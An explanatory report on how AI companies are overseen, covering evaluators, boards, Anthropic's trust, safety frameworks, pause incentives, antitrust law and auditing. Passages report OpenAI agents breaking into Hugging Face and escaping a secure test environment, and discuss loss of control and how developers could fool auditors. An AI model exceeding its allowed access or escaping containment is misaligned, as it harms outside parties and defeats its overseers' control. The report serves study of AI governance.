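### Do evaluations only make companies look responsible?

Some campaigners who want to ban superintelligence think evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that a test restrains a company only if a law prohibits releasing a model that fails, and no law does. They say the tests help companies look responsible while using up money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for such a law.

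These critics also think evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong side. In their view, if experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, the company should have to show that it won't. Under current practice, the company can go ahead unless someone else shows that a particular model is dangerous.

METR's review of the employee survey illustrates the difference. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. If the company had needed to prove its case before continuing, it would have had to find better evidence. But Anthropic had already been selling the model for months, and it kept selling it.

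METR told readers not to treat its test of Sol as robust oversight that the public could rely on, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. But it thinks evaluators and companies should work out now how to run these tests, without the friction that a formal oversight relationship would add. It also wants regular outside assessment throughout the industry.

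Other defenders say that a law requiring tests will be easier to pass and enforce if people already know how to run them. They also point out that the European Union, California and New York have passed AI laws, some with help from evaluators' work. These laws answer the complaint that there is no regulation at all, but California's and New York's mainly require companies to publish their safety policies and report incidents, and don't let an evaluator block a model.

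The critics are right that evaluations have restrained companies very little, but it is less clear that evaluations have protected companies from criticism. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", a bold claim given what Apollo had said about its tests. But she used Apollo's statement to argue that governments should set binding rules, because the companies can't be trusted to slow down on their own. An unfavourable review can help the campaign for a law, at least if people don't stop reading where the evaluator agrees that the risk is low.

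Like Bak-Coleman, The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) objects that evaluators are too close to the companies. It complains that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate and colleague of Amodei. METR's admission that it left out unflattering claims, partly to protect its working relationships, is stronger evidence of the problem, because the omissions affected all four companies regardless of personal ties.

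## Can a board or trust restrain its own company?

Unlike outside evaluators, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own overseers could stop a model's release, at least on paper. OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days.

### What an overseer needs

A company's overseers may have the power to appoint its directors, dismiss its chief executive or block a release, or they may only receive reports. A veto over releases is the easiest of these powers to use for safety, because firing the chief executive is a drastic response to one bad decision and appointing directors is a slow one.

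Suppose a trust elects five of a company's nine directors and learns on Monday that management plans a dangerous release on Friday. If all five agree with the trust, they can vote to stop the release. If two of them don't, the trust has four days to replace them, and the new directors must then vote against executives who know the model far better than they do.

Overseers also have to hear about a problem in time, which is hard if management decides what they see. They need money for staff and advisers, and legal standing to go to court if management ignores them. They also need allies among the people the company depends on. Stasavage found that the English Crown's creditors were safe only while their allies held power in Parliament, and OpenAI's board similarly depended on allies.

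### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped what investors could earn from it, and left the nonprofit's board in control. Altman helped design this structure, and in June 2023 he said it was important that the board could fire him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* points out that the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, so they were free to fire him even if investors lost billions.

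OpenAI's directors did not always know what the company was doing. Much of the evidence comes from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati did not believe he was telling the truth. Altman testified that he is honest.

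The board learned more when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, took his concerns to fellow director Helen Toner. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Toner's testimony that no single event led to Altman's firing. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight.

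On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors voted to remove Altman. They told the public little more than that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, notes that even Murati and Sutskever signed the letter demanding Altman's return. The employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because many owned shares and expected to sell some soon at a valuation above $80 billion.

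The directors might have won some allies by explaining themselves. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had wanted to know what incidents led to the decision and was "very worried that the employees were going to leave en masse", as The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’* reports.

The board could also have refused to give in. Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. But Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology, so the same people could have continued their work there without a nonprofit board above them. Altman returned, and of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

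This damaging decision was reversed, but the reversal is weaker evidence about what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the firing came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. Some employees might have sided with directors who could show them an alarming test result.

### What two attorneys general obtained

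In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have kept a stake in the company and funded causes such as health and education.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the legal standing to object. California's supervises charities that operate in the state. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under pressure from both, OpenAI dropped the plan. In October 2025 it instead became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation.

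The Delaware conditions and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) include these terms:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
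- The Foundation keeps a Safety and Security Committee with an effective right of approval over the company's actions on those subjects. The committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives whatever its directors regularly receive.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a material weakening of its own rights.

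A San Francisco court settles disputes over the California agreement, and OpenAI can't end it without the attorney general's written consent. So the nonprofit's powers now have an outside enforcer, which they lacked in practice in 2023.

The attorneys general forced OpenAI to give up something it badly wanted, and the change has lasted. They had investigators, legal authority and good timing, since OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring. Musk tried to undo the for-profit structure afterwards, but a jury rejected his lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The attorneys general no longer have a restructuring to approve, so they would now have to enforce their terms through investigations and the courts.

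The terms also leave several gaps. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, objects that the company's charter does not define "safety and security decisions". Training a much larger model might count as one, or management might call it a business decision. The Foundation's power also comes from a special class of shares that its own board may choose to give up. California would get notice of a change of control, but not an automatic veto.

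Other shareholders also have some power over the directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that opposed the original plan, explains that shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation owned 26% of the company. If every share carries one vote, investors would need about 90% of the remaining shares to remove a director whom the Foundation wanted to keep. Directors would be easier to remove if the Foundation sold its stake, which Bracy notes it can do without losing its right to appoint them.

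The biggest weakness is that the two boards are mostly the same people. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, counts nine of the Foundation's 11 directors who also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation considered replacing the company's directors, most of the voters would be deciding whether to remove themselves. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". It probably does make decisions quicker, but the reason to have a second board is that it can disagree with the first.

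### Has OpenAI's safety committee stopped anything?

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That September it became an independent committee without him, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

The committee has delayed releases. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial that the committee "formally requested a delay" twice, and that its requests for more information had held up models on many other occasions. Kolter added that there had been no pushback. This is the best evidence that an AI company's internal overseers can restrain it. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A three-month delay during a race with Google could hurt the company far more than a week's delay to finish some paperwork.

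It is also unclear what the committee knew before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had seen related problems for weeks. On 27 June, its staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not have to be stopped, and on 7 July they resumed the tests after the agents had crashed an internal server. OpenAI says the committee oversaw the investigation after the break-in, but nobody has said publicly whether management told the committee about the earlier warnings while it could still have acted on them.

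The committee needs staff to find such things out for itself. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a critic of the restructuring, described the committee as four part-time volunteers with no permanent staff. Not For Private Gain found no public sign by September 2026 that this had changed, although the Foundation had hired staff for its grantmaking. The Foundation can afford to hire staff for the committee too. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on its wealth. But much of that wealth depends on OpenAI's share price, and the Foundation will receive extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed.

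The committee became more independent in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation that METR grew out of, joined it. He sits on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 15% within three years and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. He is unlikely to approve a release just to please management, but he is only one member of the committee, and the others all joined before him.

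Later that month OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns among the company's own researchers. The head of safety systems explained the delay to the press, so it looks like management made the decision. The committee may have played a part, or management may have expected the committee to object.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

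After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, customers and investors asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. TIME reports that the company's top lawyer, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't. That was good news for investors, but an overseer may sometimes need to remove a chief executive quickly.

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its trustees must pursue the company's stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, rather than support shareholders or a family. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and they elect their successors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes a plan for five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Trustees may not directly own Anthropic's stock, so they don't gain when its price rises, unlike OpenAI's Foundation, which gains when OpenAI's stock rises.

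The trust's power comes from a single Class T share. Under the original plan, the trust would elect more directors as time passed and Anthropic raised money, reaching a majority within four years. It now has the right to elect and remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly. It would have to persuade its directors to do so or replace them with others who would. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trust also can't veto releases.

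The trustees also depend on Anthropic for much of what they know. Under the 2023 design, the company had to notify them of actions that could significantly change it or its business. That would cover a merger, but perhaps not a worrying test result from an unreleased model.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can lawfully accept lower profits for the sake of its mission. But Anthropic is not controlled by a charity, as OpenAI is, so no attorney general has the same duty to protect its mission that the attorneys general of California and Delaware have at OpenAI. If the trustees became too friendly with management, it is hard to see which outsider could make them do their job.

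There is no public case of the trust removing a director or overruling management on anything costly. That could be because the trustees agree with management, settle disagreements in private, or are too weak or too trusting to object.

### Who does the founders' vote bind?

When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it disclosed a second special share, Class F, which belongs to a company of its seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Public investors have one vote per share and could not outvote Class F even if they all voted together.

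The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the founders decides how to cast that vote, so Amodei needs three of the other six to agree with him. The arrangement ends once the number of founders at the company has been below three for 90 days, according to Fortune's October 2026 article on Anthropic's dual-class structure. If only three were left, two people could control a shareholder vote at a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

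The founders' share restricts investors but not the founders. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Fortune notes that they can do this without losing any voting power. The pledge weakens their financial motive to cut corners, which is good for safety. It also means they would lose less money if they ran the company badly, and investors still couldn't outvote them.

The trust restricts the founders, because the directors it elects could dismiss any of them from management. But KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations. Her committee seat doesn't let her choose the trust's directors, but she may influence who fills the other board seats.

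The trust's power over the founders also depends on who can change its terms. Fortune reports that the trust's powers have no end date but that Anthropic can amend them. In 2023 Anthropic expected most changes to need the trustees' consent, but it also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without that consent. If that override still applies and the founders' shares count towards it, the founders could block any attempt by investors to weaken the trust. They could also weaken it themselves if enough other shareholders agreed. If the threshold were 75%, for example, they would need about half of the public's votes. The trust would therefore be much easier for the founders to weaken than for investors.

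A direct conflict could resemble OpenAI's. Suppose the trust's directors fired Amodei over a release and the other six founders took his side. The directors would have the legal authority to do this, but several of the founders are among the people who run the company and whom its staff know best. The trustees would need to explain their reasons quickly and convincingly, with evidence that Anthropic might consider too sensitive to publish.

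### Meta's Oversight Board and Google's ethics council

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets outsiders make one narrow kind of decision. Its Oversight Board began hearing cases in 2020. Users can appeal to the board when Meta removes a post or refuses to remove one, and Meta has promised to obey its ruling on that post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to but doesn't have to adopt.

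Meta put $130 million into an independent trust to pay for its Oversight Board and added $150 million in 2022. It can't take that money back if it dislikes a ruling, so the board's members are safer than an auditor who might lose next year's contract. But the trust will eventually run out of money, and Meta decides whether to add more.

A Cambodian case shows the difference between the board's binding orders and its recommendations. In January 2023, Prime Minister Hun Sen threatened his opponents with violence in a Facebook video, which Meta left up because it judged the video newsworthy. The board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him. Cambodia still barred the board's members from the country, so even the binding part of the ruling lost Meta some goodwill with a government.

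The board's most prominent case came after Facebook suspended Donald Trump in January 2021. The board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook could not leave it open-ended, and Facebook then set a term of two years. Meta has therefore accepted binding rulings on important posts, though it had asked for this one. It has kept control of policy that affects its whole business. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for announcing these changes hastily and outside its usual procedure.

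On 26 March 2019, Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had given any advice.

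The council had no real power over Google, which gave up very little by closing it. Meta's board would be harder to abandon because it has a separate budget, a staff and years of published rulings. But the board's binding decisions cover only individual posts, which Meta can remove without changing its products. A similar board at an AI company might decide whether a user's account should stay banned but have no say over which models the company trains.

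### Board committees under the accord

The White House accord also calls for a board committee at each frontier developer to act on auditors' reports, but *Trump's AI Accord*, in The National Law Review, notes that the accord assigns no federal agency to check compliance.

OpenAI already had its Safety and Security Committee. In its October filing, Anthropic disclosed a safety and risk committee of two directors who are not Anthropic executives, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. It is unclear whether Anthropic created it because of the accord. There is no clear public evidence that Google, Meta or xAI has set up a new committee to meet its commitment.

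No committee is publicly known to have used an auditor's report to overrule management since the accord. Only two months have passed, and OpenAI's assessors signed their agreements in mid-November, so the committees may have had little to act on. Anthropic's committee will have to work part-time, since Narasimhan's main job is running Novartis, one of the world's largest drug companies.

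## What happens when a commitment becomes costly?

Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 had already made voluntary commitments to an earlier administration, with no penalty for breaking them. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were among the seven companies that agreed to those eight commitments in July 2023, and Nvidia was among the nine that joined later.

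### What became of the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Two of them independently answered every question for each company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

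The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments, because the researchers gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish only some of this information.

The companies did best where keeping the promise also helped them sell their products. All 16 reported what their models can do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. On protecting model weights from theft, the average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some secrecy makes sense there, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help thieves. The eight companies that scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses have less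 of an excuse, because such a scheme works only if people know about it.

Some of the promises were too vague to break. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child exploitation. We also can't tell from the study how much the promises changed what companies did, since a company might have done the same things without signing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report after six months what they did about each commitment.

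Companies also scored poorly on a later scorecard, the 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe. No company got more than a C+, according to EA Crux Project's *Racing Dynamics*.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Wang and colleagues mostly measured promises that were easy to keep. Safety frameworks are a harder test, because they can require a company to delay its best product. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It required Anthropic to put stricter safeguards in place if a model crossed a stated level of ability, such as in helping someone make a biological weapon.

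Anthropic's policy went through nine versions in less than three years, and the company keeps a public log of the changes, including unflattering ones (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it admitted to several small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days past the three-month deadline, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make the policy more flexible, and it extended the deadline to six months.

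In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to a model for the first time. The same month, it changed a footnote so that its security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing model weights. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a foreign state's control. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it loosened the standard just as the company had to meet it.

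The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Many of its plans now appear in a published roadmap, and Anthropic describes them as "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" rather than hard commitments. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

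Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
- Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade them to act.
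- One company might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND which concluded that nobody can currently protect model weights from the most capable state hackers.

Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose. That is a fair point, and it was honest to change the rule openly. Still, the third reason is weaker than it seems, because a developer that can't build the required safeguards can always comply by not building the model. Anthropic couldn't comply alone and also stay at the frontier.

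In a list that thezvi reproduces, Nathan Calvin complains that version 3 abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about the risk. Anthropic later added a sentence clarifying that it can still pause whenever it thinks best. But any company can do that, so the sentence doesn't commit Anthropic to anything.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, is more sympathetic. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep. It also welcomes the roadmap and the risk reports, but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI's main concern is that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

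Some revisions tightened the policy. Since April 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and has had to approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly, which gives them some of the information they lacked. The company has also met at least one of its voluntary goals early, though it set the goal and judged the result itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, which the company finished in October, almost three months ahead of schedule.

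Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the structure of version 3.0. Four months later, the company decided it had reached one of the policy's thresholds, the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it decided this "based on what we expect from future models". The company doesn't think its newest released model meets the threshold, though it is uncertain about that too.

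Anthropic had loosened its policy about nine months before it reached a threshold of this kind. It openly said in February that it wanted to restructure the policy before the higher levels arrived. A company that changes a rule in advance faces much milder consequences than one that breaks it, since there is no breach for anyone to punish. Anthropic may now tighten the policy. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is considering an update to keep humans in control of how it develops frontier models.

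### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system with weaker protections. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

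Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism. The obvious objection is that the least careful developer could end up setting the standard for everyone. OpenAI's conditions would prevent the worst version of this if OpenAI followed them strictly, but OpenAI also decides whether it has met them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the new text, argues that the framework is too vague about how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". The review also notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical, its highest level of danger.

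### A pause that cost something

OpenAI faced this question in August 2026, when it decided that its unreleased Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by stopping reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened security and monitoring. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved well. That run was still on hold when OpenAI published the account on 18 August.

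OpenAI reported that this was very expensive and delayed its research. Many of its experiments with Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watched. Staff who received an urgent alert had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. Otherwise, they were expected to stop the activity.

Sam Altman presented the pause as keeping a promise. SmarterX, a marketing company's blog, quotes him as writing "we always said we would take action" if the models' abilities were outstripping work on safety. He deserves some credit for that, since OpenAI did not say that its framework required a pause and so seems to have gone further than its written rules. In late September, according to Fortune, OpenAI's agents again escaped from a secure test environment, and it paused training a second time.

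But the pause also served OpenAI's own interests, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits or a government order. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so the pause probably delayed it by only a few weeks. No written rule set the terms of the pause, so OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough to resume. This case is better evidence that a developer will stop briefly after a frightening incident than that it will stop for long because of a test result.

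### Two companies and an inspector

The pressure on these promises doesn't require anybody to be reckless. Suppose two developers both have costly safeguards, and each has to decide whether to keep them. The numbers show how well one company does, depending on what its rival chooses:

| | Rival keeps safeguards | Rival relaxes them |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps safeguards | 3 | 1 |
| Company relaxes them | 4 | 2 |

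The company gains 1 by relaxing, whatever the rival does. As with the choice to slow down, both therefore relax and get 2 each, although both would have preferred 3 each.

Now suppose a company loses 1.5 if somebody catches it relaxing, perhaps because customers leave or a regulator fines it. If the chance of detection is one half, the expected penalty is 0.75, which is still less than the gain of 1. If the chance is 80%, the expected penalty is 1.2, and relaxing no longer makes sense. The two are equal when

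1.5 × *p* = 1

where *p* is the chance of detection. Keeping the safeguards is therefore the better choice only if detection is likelier than two in three. This is true whatever the rival does, so a company no longer has to trust its rival to be good. It only has to believe that the inspector is.

A larger penalty can make up for a weaker inspector. A penalty of 3 deters cheating if the detection rate is above one in three, but a penalty below 1 doesn't deter it even if detection is certain. If the penalty is 1.5 and the inspector wrongly accuses one honest company in ten, honesty carries an expected penalty of 0.15, and the detection rate has to exceed about 77%. Such mistakes are likely if Anthropic is right that even a developer often can't tell whether its own model has crossed a threshold.

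Amodei believes the market can partly penalise a company for relaxing its commitments. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which staff and customers favour the company with the more responsible practices, and its rivals copy them. This would reduce what a company gains by relaxing its safeguards, but only for safeguards that staff and customers can see. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to do the same, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second place.

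This makes OpenAI's clause about rivals look a little better. If a rival knows that OpenAI will quickly match any relaxation, it can expect to end up with 2 rather than 4, so it has a reason to keep its safeguards. This works only if OpenAI can find out what its rival has done and the rival knows it can. Without reliable inspection, OpenAI might miss a real breach, or drop its own safeguards because of a rumour.

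### When would rivals choose to pause?

In the table, relaxing is always tempting, but that changes if the players fear the result enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), by a team mainly from KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute, models two states that can each race to build superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which harms both sides.

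The best choice depends on how far ahead one state is, how much better it is to win than to lose, how uncertain the race is, and how bad it would be to lose control. There are four possible outcomes:

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause, because each is more afraid of losing control than of losing the race.
- In Preemption, both race, even if they know it could end in disaster. This is most likely when they are neck and neck.
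- In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it doesn't.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing.

Suppose two equally capable states compete for a winner-take-all prize, and a safe win is worth 1. Under the paper's formulas, in the less uncertain of its two cases, both states race if the harm from losing control is below about 1.6, are in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and pause if it is above 8.9. In the more uncertain case, these boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 because racing does less to improve a state's chances.

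Outside inspection is most promising in Trust, where it could be enough by itself, because a state that can see its rival has paused no longer wants to race. The two companies in the earlier table are in a form of Preemption, where inspection is useless without a penalty. In Subversion, inspection would only confirm that the laggard has not paused.

The model is about states, and it probably makes a pause look easier than it would be for companies. A state would bear much of the damage from a catastrophe on its own territory, but a company's shareholders would bear little of it, so they have less reason to fear one. There are also more than two leading developers, and Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to make a pause harder to sustain. They also model a single decision, whereas real developers can switch between pausing and racing from month to month.

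The paper argues that fear of losing control is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes. This evidence shows that people are worried, but not how much of a lead a government would give up. In Moral Weights' *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the paper, the team accepts that problems of trust and verification could prevent a pause that both sides want.

China's reaction to Amodei's plan in September illustrates the fourth outcome. Amodei hoped to slow frontier AI development and widen the American lead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the state newspaper China Daily compared the plan to a club that had written its rules before announcing the guest list. Those who are behind have little reason to join a pause they see as a way to keep them there.

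### Could developers lawfully agree to slow down?

American developers that wanted to pause together, and could check on each other, could still break antitrust law by agreeing to do so. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most agreements between competitors, but they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this group, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

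Safety may not be a good enough defence against an antitrust claim. An association of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. A court might be more lenient with AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought their products. But a company that relied on this defence could face years of litigation and have to pay three times the damages.

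Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work also make it riskier in court. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal danger because there is no agreement, but rivals can get ahead. A contract between the companies, with inspections and penalties, would be written evidence against them. In a middle option, each company would sign its own contract with the same auditor, who would run tests and trigger pauses. That is easier to defend, although one company's failed test could still hold back another company's product.

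Before Amodei's September essay, Anthropic had said in another essay, which Felstead discusses, that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought pausing alone would mostly change who was in front. In September Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before giving people more confidence in its safety. He was right about evaluators, since each company can invite them without asking its rivals, but a joint limit on speed needs the rivals' agreement.

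Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make these products in a federal court in California, seeking to represent other subscribers too. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions worth less, and that this began with the employees' open letter in July. According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, they object only to "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down on its own for safety. Their lead lawyer also says that AI could kill us all if private deals between these companies control its safety.

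The public evidence for such a deal looks thin. Amodei made a proposal and three other leaders said they supported it, but that is not the same as agreeing on a limit. Anthropic released another leading model in November. Still, the lawsuit could make companies more cautious even if it fails. Lawyers who read it will advise executives to say less to one another about slowing down, even in conversations that would be legal.

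Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI developers because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. He would rather have the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission explain which kinds of cooperation on safety they would accept. The two agencies have already opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. Felstead notes that several respondents asked for legal protection for AI developers that work together on safety.

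Guidance would help companies that mainly fear the federal government. It wouldn't bind state attorneys general, who can bring their own cases, and it wouldn't have stopped the four subscribers from suing. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of ability. They would then be obeying Congress, so they wouldn't need an agreement with their rivals or a waiver.

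## What would make outside verification hard to fake or withdraw?

A law that made developers stop at a specified level of ability, as Felstead proposes, would need somebody to measure that level. A developer could mislead the auditors, for instance by giving them a tamer model than the one its own staff use, or send them away as soon as they found something. An audit therefore needs both deeper access, so that it is harder to fake and auditors see more than what management shows them, and a contract that nobody can cancel.

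### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, is the most detailed plan for making verification hard to fake. It describes what auditors should examine and how sure they could be of the result. The audits would cover four risks: deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. For each risk, auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

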